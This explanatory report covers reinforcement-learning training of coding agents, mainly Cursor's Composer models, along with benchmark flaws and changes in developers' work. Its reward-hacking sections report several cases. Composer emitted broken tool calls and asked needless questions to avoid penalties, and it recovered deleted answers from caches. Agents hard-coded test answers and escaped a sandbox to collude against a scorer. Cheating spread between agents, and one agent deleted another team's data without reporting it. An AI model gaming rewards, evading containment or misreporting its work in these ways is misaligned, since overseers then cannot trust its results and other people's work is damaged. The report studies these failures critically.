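The longer attempt uses five extra units on both tasks, but those units add about four times as much to the penalty on the easy one. The large penalties on the hard task have little effect by themselves, because training compares attempts at the same task and the part they share cancels out. Training therefore pushes the model strongly to answer simple requests quickly and gives it more freedom to keep working on difficult ones. According to Cursor, the model also learned to save turns by making several tool calls at once.

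### What CursorBench measures

Cursor's private benchmark is called CursorBench. *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026) explains that the company's engineers record what they asked an agent to do and the pull request they eventually submitted. An agent grades the solutions, so more than one can count as correct.

CursorBench tasks have a median of 181 changed lines, compared with 7 to 10 in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual, a version with other programming languages. Their median request is 390 characters long, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in public benchmarks.

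In one task, an engineer complains that a job reported failure after three attempts even though the second and third had succeeded. The agent gets the code and the production logs, which contain unrelated warnings. The cause is a build tool that translated one line of code incorrectly, so the error from the first attempt stayed in memory.

Cursor reported these scores, in per cent:

| Benchmark | Kimi K2.5 in Cursor's tests | Kimi K2.5 as reported by its maker | Composer 2 |
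|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | – | 61.3 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |

Composer 2 scored 25 points higher on CursorBench than its base model, Kimi, which put it between Claude Opus 4.6 (58.2%) and GPT-5.4 (63.9%). The gain came from both continued pretraining and reinforcement learning, and Cursor did not publish a score for the model between the two phases. Part of the gain may come from learning to use Cursor's harness, which Kimi had not been trained to use.

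CursorBench is Cursor's own benchmark, and Composer 2's gains elsewhere are smaller. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 scores less than a point higher than Moonshot reports for the original model. These results don't show whether CursorBench is a better guide to the work Cursor's customers do or Composer 2 simply fits Cursor's tasks especially well.

Training data can also compromise a private benchmark. A later model, Grok 4.5, had an advantage on CursorBench because its training data accidentally included an old copy of Cursor's codebase. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* discloses the mistake and omits the score.

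### Training on live use

A simulated environment can reproduce a developer's computer quite well, but it's much harder to simulate the developer. Cursor therefore also trains on real sessions, a method that Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe as a repeating cycle:

1. Customers use the current version of the model, and Cursor collects billions of tokens from their sessions.
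2. Software turns their responses into rewards. A user who keeps an edit has given a good sign, and one who sends an annoyed follow-up has given a bad one.
3. The training program updates the weights.
4. Cursor runs the new version on its benchmarks, including CursorBench, and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse.

The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day. The short cycle also means that nearly all the data comes from the version being trained.

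Cursor ran an A/B test of the method, giving different users different versions of Composer 1.5, the predecessor of Composer 2. The agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses came 10.3% faster. Jackson and colleagues give only these percentage changes, without the underlying rates, the number of users or the margins of error. The improvements are modest, but they add up if Cursor can repeat them many times.

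These signals can miss important faults. An edit may persist because nobody has noticed the bug in it, and a user who gives up in frustration may not complain. Cursor usually gets its feedback within an hour, so a security hole or a maintenance problem that appears months later has no effect on the reward. A model can also game live rewards, as Composer did. Longer tasks will make feedback rarer, but Jackson and colleagues expect each response to be more informative, because the user will be judging a finished result.

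### After Composer 2

Composer 2.5 followed in May 2026, built on the same Kimi model. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a new way to address the credit assignment problem. If the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error, and solves the task hundreds of calls later, the final reward barely reflects the mistake. Cursor now inserts a hint at that point in the recorded session, such as a list of the available tools, and calculates what the model would have done with the hint. It then trains the model, on that turn only, to behave that way without the hint.

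Composer 2.5 trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, because the model had begun to solve most of the existing ones. To make some of the new tasks, an agent removes a feature from a working codebase while keeping the rest functional. The model then has to rebuild the feature, and its reward is based on the feature's original tests.

Cursor then began training larger models with SpaceXAI, the AI business of SpaceX. Grok 4.5, released in July 2026, was trained partly on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, much of which shows how developers and agents work together. Engineers specified problems and how to check the solutions, and large groups of agents built and tested the training environments, some of which Cursor estimates would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build. Grok 4.7 started from a larger model and, according to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7*, had a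 longer reinforcement learning run with more tasks that take many hours.

Cursor's specialised model, Composer 2.5, is now far less accurate than the leading models but still much cheaper. On CursorBench 4.0, which has new and longer tasks, Cursor lists it at 27.7% and $0.68 per task. At high-effort settings, Grok 4.7 scores 46.3% at $6.01 per task, and Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 57.8% at $13.43. These scores are not comparable with the 61.3% that Composer 2 reached on the earlier version of the benchmark.

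### What it costs to run the environments

Cursor gives each environment a separate virtual machine that can run a complete development setup, including a browser. Each of its clusters manages hundreds of thousands of these environments and can start more than 500 per second. Cursor also saves snapshots of unfinished work to avoid repeating a long rollout after a hardware failure.

*The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Graviet, Pešut and colleagues, 2026) measured how much time the environments take. The researchers ran fixed sequences of 150 actions on four kinds of infrastructure, excluding the time a model would need to produce the actions. The fastest took 23.4 seconds per sequence and the slowest 42.5. For a million rollouts, that comes to 6,495 and 11,811 hours of machine time. The researchers work for Daytona, which sells hosted environments, one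 of the four kinds they tested.

In real training, the environment also has to stay open while the model thinks. Du and colleagues measured an average of 920 seconds per rollout in one harness. The agent's own work took 91% of that time, setting up the environment 2%, and running the final tests 4%. Faster startup would therefore help only a little, and most of the time that could be saved is in the agent's work. Their training run made eight attempts at each of 2,699 tasks and went through the set three times, for a total of about 65,000 rollouts, or roughly 16,600 hours of environment time at the measured average. Even with asynchronous rollouts, the part of the system that updates the weights spent 41% of its time waiting for them in this harness and 66% in another.

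Finding suitable tasks also takes compute. Du and colleagues began with 36,884 candidates and removed those that were too simple, wouldn't run or had faulty checks. They then had a model attempt each remaining task four times and kept the ones it solved one to three times, because a task gives no training signal if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. A model trained on 951 screened tasks improved, while one trained on a random sample of 951 unscreened tasks performed the same as before training.

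### What other developers disclose

OpenAI and Anthropic have published much less about how they train coding agents. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing Codex* that it had used reinforcement learning on real coding tasks in a range of environments to train a model that writes code in a human style, follows instructions closely and reruns tests until they pass. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, which describes the model's training and safety tests, lists broad types of training data, such as public web pages and data from users who had agreed to share it. Neither document gives a reward formula or a breakdown of the coding tasks.

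Developers of open-weight models release more, since anyone can download the model and continue its training, as Cursor did with Kimi. But the weights don't reveal the training data or rewards. Du and colleagues, most of whom work at Huawei, released their training software and task set along with their trained models. Cursor described its methods in detail but kept its training data private, and *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists the additional pretraining and fine-tuning data for Composer 2.5 as undisclosed. Outsiders can therefore study Cursor's methods, but they can't repeat the training run to find out which ones improved the model.

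## What goes wrong when passing tests earns the reward?

A test suite is a list of examples. Users want code that also works on inputs the tests don't include, and they usually want qualities that tests don't measure, such as a fix their colleagues can read. A reward based on tests leaves out both, so training can reinforce code that users don't want.

### Three ways to count the days in February

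Suppose a user asks for a function that gives the number of days in February for any year. The project has four visible tests, for 2000, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The correct rule is that a year has a leap day if it is divisible by 4, except that a century year must be divisible by 400. An agent might write any of these versions:

- The lookup returns 29 for 2000 and 2024, and 28 for every other year.
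- The short rule returns 29 for every year divisible by 4.
- The full rule also handles century years.

| Year tested | Right answer | Lookup | Short rule | Full rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 (visible) | 29 | 29 | 29 | 29 |
| 2023 (visible) | 28 | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| 2024 (visible) | 29 | 29 | 29 | 29 |
| 2025 (visible) | 28 | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| 2028 (hidden) | 29 | **28** | 29 | 29 |
| 1900 (hidden) | 28 | 28 | **29** | 28 |

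All three versions earn full reward on the visible tests, so every advantage is zero and training does not favour the correct one. If the reward also penalises effort, as Cursor's does, the lookup might even earn the highest reward.

The two hidden tests change this. With partial credit, each wrong version now scores 5/6. If one attempt in a group of eight uses the full rule, it gets an advantage of 2.65 and the other seven get −0.38. But each hidden test catches only one of the two faults. The lookup gets 1900 right by luck, because it returns 28 for every year it doesn't list. Even the full rule gives the wrong answer for a historian working on English parish registers, because England kept the older Julian calendar until 1752 and February 1700 had 29 days there. The tests wouldn't cover this case because it wasn't in the request.

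The short rule could be an honest mistake, but the lookup is reward hacking because it earns the reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from a nonprofit that warns of catastrophic risks from AI, reports that agents often hard-code answers in this way or exploit the tests themselves, sometimes against explicit instructions. It also cites a finding that models gave an explicit rationale in their written reasoning in 72% of reward-hacking episodes, which suggests that they often treat the exploit as a legitimate solution.

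### Broken tool calls and needless questions

Cursor's live training of Composer, in which customers' reactions supply the reward, led to two well-documented cases. Jackson and colleagues describe both.

In the first case, the training program scored only responses whose tool calls were valid and discarded the rest. Composer learned to emit a broken tool call when it was likely to fail at a task, which let it avoid a negative reward. Suppose a good response scores 1 and a bad one −1. If Composer has a 20% chance of success, an attempt averages −0.6, while a broken call gets 0. The discarded examples couldn't teach the model anything directly, but training kept making failed attempts less likely, and some of the lost probability presumably went to broken calls, which were never penalised. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken tool calls as negative examples.

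In the second case, Composer began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. This was harder to recognise, because a clarifying question is often the right response to a vague request. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. A quirk in the reward function meant this incentive never reversed, and without a correction the model would have edited less and less. Cursor noticed the falling edit rate through its monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate, but it hasn't published the new formula. A flat penalty for questions would have been a poor choice, because it would have pushed the model to guess what ambiguous requests meant.

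Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking a bigger risk but also easier to catch. In a simulated environment, successful cheating shows up only as a higher score, whereas a customer notices when the assistant stops doing its job. The argument has some merit, but Cursor found the second problem by monitoring its own statistics.

### Recovering deleted code

Simulated tasks have loopholes too. Cursor found that when Composer 2.5 had to rebuild a deleted feature to pass the feature's original tests, it sometimes recovered parts of the answer instead of working them out. In one attempt, the model decoded a cache left by a Python type checker, a program that looks for mismatched kinds of data, and found a deleted function's signature (its name and inputs). In another, it decompiled Java bytecode, the compiled form of a Java program, to reconstruct the interface of a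 third-party library.

It is debatable how bad this is. A developer who had lost some source code might do the same, and her employer would approve. In training, though, it rewards the model for searching through leftover files when the task was meant to teach it to build features. The signature is especially useful if the tests call the function by an exact name that the request doesn't give. A working feature with a different function name would then fail, and the leftover file would be one of the few ways to pass.

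Cursor found these cases with monitoring agents. It doesn't say how it changed the reward or the tasks afterwards. Removing caches and compiled files from the environment would close these two loopholes, but someone has to know that the files exist.

In *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, a podcast from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, Composer 2's research lead Federico Cassano said that models behave differently when they recognise that an environment is simulated, and try tricks to get more reward. If he is right, more realistic environments might reduce some of the cheating as well as prepare the model for real work.

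### Cheating that spreads to other agents and tasks

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer.

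Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested how cheating spreads between agents. The 17 experiments used six leading models and 20,111 agents, and the agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected", and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat.

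The cheating also carried over to new work. Vaid gave agents a different problem and an empty record. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

These experiments changed what the agents read but not their weights, so they show the effect of examples the agents saw while working, not the effect of training. The instruction about visible tests may also have led some agents to treat passing the tests as the real goal. The results still matter to anyone who runs many agents on one codebase, because the next agent can still copy a rejected cheat that stays in the shared history.

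Faisal reports that Anthropic published research in August 2026 in which cheating that models learned during training later developed into more serious misalignment, meaning behaviour their developers did not intend. A faulty reward in a coding task could therefore affect how a model behaves in work unrelated to code.

### How often current agents cheat

The security company Gray Swan has tested 20 models for reward hacking and publishes the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026. It measures the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. The scenarios come from 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times.

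Gray Swan counts it as cheating if an agent tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, the agent has to free space in a build cache, a store of compiled files that several teams share. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. The deletion freed the space, so a test that checked only the disk would have counted this as a success.

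| Model | Runs with cheating (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8 |

The four open-weight models fell between 16.6% and 44.1%. The intervals are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5), so the order of the best few models means little. But the difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be noise, and models from the same company can differ a lot, as Google's range shows. Reinforcement learning by itself doesn't explain the gap, since OpenAI also uses it for coding agents and its models cheat least. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

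The rates apply to Gray Swan's scenarios, and a developer can't infer from them how often an agent will cheat in an ordinary week. They also depend on the definition of cheating. In its cybersecurity tests, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the permitted scope or breaks an explicit rule. AISI uses a language model to find such actions and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the model may miss some.

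User reports give a rough idea of which problems people notice. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, which a language model sorted into overlapping categories. Only 217 concern reward hacking and 45 concern tampering with tests, while 1,566 concern overeager agents that did more than the user asked. Nobody has verified the reports, and an agent that quietly weakens a test is much less likely to draw a complaint than one that deletes a folder.

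### Why OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified

The same weakness affects benchmarks, where tests decide a published score instead of a reward. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for abandoning the benchmark, which the company helped create.

The first is that many of the remaining failures came from faulty tests. Over six months, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI picked out the 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

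In 49 of these, the tests were too narrow and rejected working solutions over details of how the code was written. For example, a user of pylint, a tool that checks Python code, asked for its diagrams to show the types that programmers had declared. The human fix added a function called get_annotation, and the tests import that function by name. That name isn't in the issue, so if a correct solution uses a different one, the tests crash before any of them run.

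In another 26, the tests were too wide and checked for things the task hadn't asked for. One task from SymPy describes a function that misses a root of an equation. The human pull request fixed that bug and two others, and the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the bug in the description and then failed the tests for the other two. The last seven problems had other faults.

The audit covered only hard problems, so its 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the 500. If no model could solve any of them fairly, a model that solved everything else would score 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time.

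The second reason is contamination, which means that a model has seen the benchmark's problems or answers during training. OpenAI noticed it when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of these, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called edit_only that the issue didn't clearly ask for. The model's reasoning showed that it had learned about the parameter from the release notes of a later version of Django.

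To see how common this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns. All three had memorised some of the material. GPT-5.2 reproduced an exact fix from a short hint, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the changed code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recalled a fix, including its line numbers, from the task's identifier alone. Memorisation helps most on tasks whose tests require details that the task description leaves out. A model that had seen more of the answers could therefore score higher without being any better at fixing bugs.

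OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. It found some contamination there too, but less often, and no model could recite a complete fix. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* later traced similar flaws in coding evaluations to the ordinary pull requests the evaluations come from. Developers write these tests to confirm one particular change, often after a long discussion, not to judge every possible solution. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations, now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

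### Patches that pass but that maintainers would reject

Narrow and wide tests make agents look worse than they are, while missing tests make them look better. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, measured the effect of missing tests in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) by asking maintainers of SWE-bench projects whether they would accept the agents' patches. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed every test.

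The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that four maintainers from three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 contributions by AI. They rejected many for failing to fix the underlying problem rather than for style. According to daily.dev's summary of *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, they rejected others for poor code quality or for damaging unrelated code. On average, the share of patches that maintainers would merge was 24 percentage points lower than the benchmark score.

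Maintainers don't always agree with each other and might reject some human work too, so METR also had them review human-written patches and adjusted for the result. The finding of roughly one half includes this adjustment.

The comparison is still somewhat unfair to the agents. They had one try and no feedback, while a human contributor can revise a pull request that draws criticism, so METR doesn't treat the result as a basic limit on what agents can do. The agents also date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and the three projects are mature and may have stricter standards than most company code. There was some weaker evidence that the agents' work was improving more slowly by the maintainers' standards than by the benchmark's.

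A test-based reward would have given full marks to all the rejected patches and zero to a correct pylint fix with the wrong function name. In training, the first error reinforces bad work and the second discourages good work, so using many tasks won't necessarily make the errors cancel out.

### Hidden tests, regression gates and rubric graders

Hiding the tests prevents the simplest cheat, because an agent can't copy expected answers it hasn't seen. Hidden tests lose much of their value if the environment contains the answer in another form, as Composer 2.5's did, or if the model remembers a published fix. They also make it more damaging when the tests don't match the request. An agent can find the name get_annotation by reading the pylint tests, but has to guess it if they are hidden. Test writers therefore have to make sure the request states everything a hidden test checks. This is slow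 work, and OpenAI needed several large rounds of human review to find the faults in SWE-bench. OpenAI notes that better models now make such faults easier to detect.

A regression gate, like the one in the formula that Mehta and colleagues used, withholds the reward if a change breaks existing behaviour, but it protects only tested behaviour. SWE-bench's pass-to-pass tests are the same kind of gate, and METR's maintainers still found patches that passed them and damaged unrelated code. A gate can also block a correct change when an old test requires behaviour that the user wants to replace.

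Rubric graders can assess qualities that tests miss. Huang and colleagues had a grader choose the best of several possible next steps throughout each attempt. A strong grader can compare single actions, while a weaker one does better with longer stretches of work, where differences are easier to see, but any bad steps within the chosen stretch are kept. An attempt entered the training data only if it passed all the tests at the end, so the grader improved the choice among passing attempts but couldn't restore a correct solution that a narrow test had rejected.

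Wu and colleagues built the same limit into their reward, so a failed attempt can never outscore a passing one. This is a reasonable safeguard against a grader's mistakes, because a model rewarded for high grades may learn to produce whatever the grader rates highly instead of fixing the bug. But it also means that the February lookup, if it passed, would outscore a careful solution that failed because of a faulty test.

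Wu and colleagues also tried ranking the passing attempts, using a rubric that favoured targeted fixes over brittle ones. This comes closest to addressing the problem that METR found. It brought no clear benefit over ranking the failures alone, so they left it out of their main setup. But they measured the benefit by the share of test-graded tasks the model solved, which gives no extra credit for a less brittle fix. They would have needed maintainers to review the patches to find out whether the ranking helped.

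## How has the work of software developers changed?

Developers who work with coding agents write less code by hand. They spend more of their time describing tasks, supplying background the agent lacks, reading its output and deciding what to keep. Most of the evidence comes from asking developers about their work. Records of what they do are rarer, and the most detailed one ends in 2024, before agents were common.

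### Two years of editor logs

In *Evolving with AI*, Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed logs from 800 devices running code editors made by JetBrains, where most of the researchers work. Half the devices belonged to people who used the company's AI assistant every month from April to October 2024, and half to people who never used it. The assistant offered autocomplete and chat. The researchers estimated how much each count from the logs rose or fell from month to month, starting in October 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared.

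| Activity per month | AI users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Characters typed | +587 | +75 |
| Deletions and undos | +102 | +7.6 |
| Pastes from outside the editor | +1 | +0.4 |
| Returns to the editor from another window | +6.4 | −7.6 |
| Debugging sessions started | No clear trend | −0.46 |

AI users typed more and also deleted more. For every 100 extra characters, they made about 17 extra deletions, compared with 10 for non-users. They also switched windows more often, even though an assistant inside the editor is supposed to reduce the need to leave it.

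Developers may not notice such changes in how they work. In a separate survey of 62 professionals, 82% said AI had made them more productive, but half saw no change in how often they edited their code, and 53% saw no change in how often they switched between tasks. The logs don't isolate the assistant's effect, because people chose whether to use it and non-users may have used ChatGPT or Copilot in another window.

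### From creating to checking

Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, surveyed professional engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025, and 95 people answered both times. In April, 82% of respondents said they spent less time writing code when they used AI, and 2% said they spent more. Reviewing code was the only one of six tasks with an average rating above "about the same", and it was only slightly above.

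No single task changed significantly between the two questionnaires, but the balance shifted from creating (designing, writing and reorganising code) towards checking (reviewing, testing and debugging). The engineers rated their impressions rather than recording hours, so the study is better evidence for the direction of the change than for its size.

Vella and Blincoe call the new part of the job "supervisory engineering work", which means directing the AI, evaluating its output and correcting its mistakes. Some of this happens before any code exists, so it is more than extra code review. Respondents continued to report improved productivity, but their ratings of their concentration and mental effort got worse.

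### One engineer and four agents

A project at the Brazilian bank Itaú Unibanco gives a more detailed picture of this work. Vilas Boas, Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *One Developer Is All You Need*, describe how one engineer used four agents to build a digital signature service that the bank had planned for a team of four. The work went through these stages:

1. An agent with background material on digital signatures and the bank's outside supplier broke the product into features and drafted requirements.
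2. Devin, a commercial coding agent, turned the requirements into detailed specifications. It could read all nine of the project's repositories, because most features involved several of them.
3. The engineer divided the coding by how much judgement it needed. Copilot wrote the business rules and the parts that users would see, and the engineer reviewed each piece. Devin wrote routine code, such as connections to other systems, on its own.
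4. Automatic checks covered tests, security and accessibility, and a person tried out each feature before release.

A specification listed what was in and out of scope, which files should change, which tests had to pass and what the agent must not touch. The engineer finished no features in the first three weeks because setup took most of that time, but could reuse the specifications in later work. The engineer delivered all five features in nine weeks, half the planned time.

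The most common cause of rework was undocumented behaviour in the bank's older systems. Developers can't specify a rule they don't know about, and this engineer had four years of experience with the bank's systems. Vilas Boas and colleagues conclude that the quality of the specifications and knowledge of the institution limited the project more than the models did. The halved schedule is weak evidence about what other companies could expect, because this was a single project, the engineer helped to collect the data, and the comparison was with a plan rather than a second team.

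Agents also need direction once they have started. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026, and 57% said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when necessary. The most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than the user had asked for (51%). More than a third often had to restart a session that had become too long or confused. One respondent reported spending more time "explaining the codebase and correcting assumptions".

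### Running several agents at once

An agent that works for several minutes leaves the developer waiting. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a few participants described runs of 15 to 25 minutes, usually for prototypes or longer tasks. Participants in *ParallelPilot* (2026), a study of parallel coding, started another session while they waited. On average, they estimated spending 45% of their coding time with several AI sessions running, 49% with one and 6% with none. The proportions could be quite different among developers in general.

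Parallel agents can also change how someone approaches a problem. A researcher at Anthropic described running many copies of Claude to test different ideas at once, because testing them by hand would have taken too long.

The drawback is that developers have more to keep track of. In Wu and colleagues' survey of agent users, 58% found it very or extremely demanding to follow changes across files, sessions or agents, and 59% said the same of understanding and reviewing code they hadn't written. Yet 83% said that agents reduced their workload. These answers are compatible, since a shorter working day can still be tiring. Half of all respondents reported both a lighter workload and high demands from at least five of ten supervision activities.

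### Anthropic's study of its own staff

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. It also analysed 200,000 transcripts of internal Claude Code sessions from February and August. Anthropic sells Claude Code and its staff get early access to new versions, so they are not neutral or typical users.

In the transcripts, people gave the agent longer stretches of work. The longest run of tool calls without human input rose from an average of 9.8 to 21.2 in six months, while human messages fell from 6.2 to 4.1 per session. Building new features grew from 14% to 37% of use, and design and planning grew from 1% to 10%. These percentages are shares of use, so they don't measure how much the total amount of work grew.

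In Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, 55% of respondents used Claude every day for debugging, 42% for understanding existing code and 37% for new features. Staff estimated that Claude was involved in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier, and that it raised their productivity by 50%, up from 20%. These estimates are rough. The answers weren't anonymous, and respondents recalled the previous year's use in bands of 20 percentage points. Randomised trials have also found that developers can misjudge their own speed.

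Anthropic reports that merged pull requests per engineer per day rose by 67% when its engineering organisation adopted Claude Code. That figure comes from records, but it has no comparison group and doesn't measure the size or value of the changes.

Staff also estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened without it. Since Claude was involved in 59% of all their work, this would be about 16% of everything they did. Examples include interactive dashboards, extra documentation, exploratory experiments and fixes for small annoyances. This extra work makes the productivity estimates harder to interpret, because people had previously skipped these tasks for more important ones. An extra task is therefore probably worth less on average than one they would have done anyway.

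More than half of the respondents said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work. Some spent more time on tasks when they used Claude, because they had to clean up its code or work out what it did. Respondents also asked Claude many questions that they used to ask colleagues. Some missed those conversations, while about half said that collaboration in their team hadn't changed.

### Satisfaction and time saved at BNY

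Developers can like a tool that saves them little time. *Beyond the Commit* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 3,000 developers at the US bank BNY about GitHub Copilot. Of these, 86% were satisfied or very satisfied, but about 60% reported saving less than an hour a week.

Developers' satisfaction was only weakly correlated with the time they reported saving (r = 0.34). Nearly 400 developers were very satisfied despite saving at most about 30 minutes a week, while more than 100 who saved over two hours were neutral or dissatisfied.

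In interviews, 11 developers and managers said they judged productivity by six things: how well they could manage without help, how frustrating and mentally tiring the work was, how quickly and well they finished tasks, how easy the code was to review, whether they gained expertise, and whether the code felt like their own.

One developer wanted to compare how fast he and Copilot could write the same number of lines, while another argued that the importance of the work and its benefit to the company mattered more. Some compared Copilot to a helpful co-worker, but one complained of having to ask four or five times to get a correct answer. One manager feared that junior staff would accept working code without learning the technology, while another thought that some skills might become as dispensable as neat handwriting.

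The time saved also varied by task. One developer said that writing tests had gone from a day to an hour. Copilot saved much less time on improving old code, because most of the effort goes into understanding what to change. The study covered Copilot as an assistant, not newer agents, which can do more of the code reading themselves.

### Adoption and the share of code written by AI

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, runs the best-known survey of developers. Its *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share using any AI tool for development grew from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. Agents spread later but quickly. In *Agents on a leash* (2026), a smaller Stack Overflow survey from April, 59% of developers used agents at work and 37% used them daily, up from 14% in 2025. In the latest annual survey, reported in *The results of the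 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 66% of AI users used coding agents.

These figures don't form a single trend because the 2026 survey changed both the question about AI and the way it identifies professional developers, according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026). Respondents also choose to take part, and most hear about the survey through Stack Overflow itself.

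Figures for the share of code written by AI are even less reliable. *The Hype Meets the Data* (2026) reports on a survey of 7,258 web developers, who estimated that AI generated an average of 56% of their code in 2026, compared with 28% a year earlier. The survey's organisers, quoted in beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey*, warn that people who already use AI were probably more likely to answer.

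| Figure | What it counts | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| 79% (2025) | People using any AI tool for development | Stack Overflow respondents |
| 59% (April 2026) | People using agents at work | A smaller Stack Overflow sample |
| 66% (2026) | People using coding agents | Stack Overflow respondents who use AI |
| 56% (2026) | Code generated by AI, by developers' own estimate | Web developers |
| 59% (2025) | Work that involves Claude | Anthropic staff |

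The share of code written by AI depends on the unit counted, even if the count is exact. Suppose that in one week a developer merges one 900-line pull request written by an agent and nine that she wrote herself, totaling 100 lines. AI wrote 90% of the lines but 10% of the pull requests. Counting commits could give a third figure, because one person may record a day's work as a single commit and another as 20. Whoever does the counting also has to decide who wrote a function that an agent drafted and a developer reworked.

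Measures of how much code AI generates may include code that people discard, which never reaches users. Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise*, surveyed 57 people at a technology company, and many kept only 25% to 50% of the code that AI generated for them.

### Who else writes software

Agents let people take on programming outside their usual field. One engineer Anthropic interviewed normally works on servers but used Claude to build a complex user interface, which surprised the company's designers. Anthropic's non-technical staff also use Claude Code, mostly to troubleshoot problems such as a faulty network connection and sometimes to analyse data.

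There is less evidence from elsewhere. About 30% of Vukovic and colleagues' respondents worked in finance and operations, but the sample had a lot of programming experience overall, so these respondents may not have been new to programming. In Stack Overflow's April survey, 50% of senior executives used agents daily, compared with 40% of developers. But the question covered all kinds of work, so the executives may have been using agents for tasks such as writing reports.

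Some developers may also be working without a team. The share of Stack Overflow's respondents who are the only person in their organisation rose from 4% to 10% in a year. Stack Overflow suggests that agents make it easier to run a business alone, but layoffs could also explain the increase.

### What developers keep for themselves

Anthropic's staff mostly gave Claude work that was easy to check, self-contained, low-stakes or boring. They kept high-level design and decisions that depended on taste or on knowledge of the organisation. Some also kept the tasks they enjoyed, and one didn't use Claude for tasks likely to take less than ten minutes, which can be slower to explain than to do.

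The agent users in Wu and colleagues' survey gave similar reasons. They worked without an agent when that was faster or easier (59%), when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill (51%), or when correcting the agent would take more effort than the task itself (38%).

Developers also use AI less for riskier work. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), most AI users used it to generate code in areas they knew (67%) or to debug (61%), but only 20% used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. The survey also found that 48% trust AI output when they can easily verify it, and only 7% trust it for important decisions at work.

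Developers do not yet divide work with agents in a standard way. Wu and colleagues asked developers how independently agents worked on 11 activities. Agents had the most independence in testing and documentation, and the least in planning and security. But differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in the ratings, while differences between activities explained only 2%. Some developers closely supervised even testing, while others let an agent plan on its own.

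## What have randomised trials found about developers' speed?

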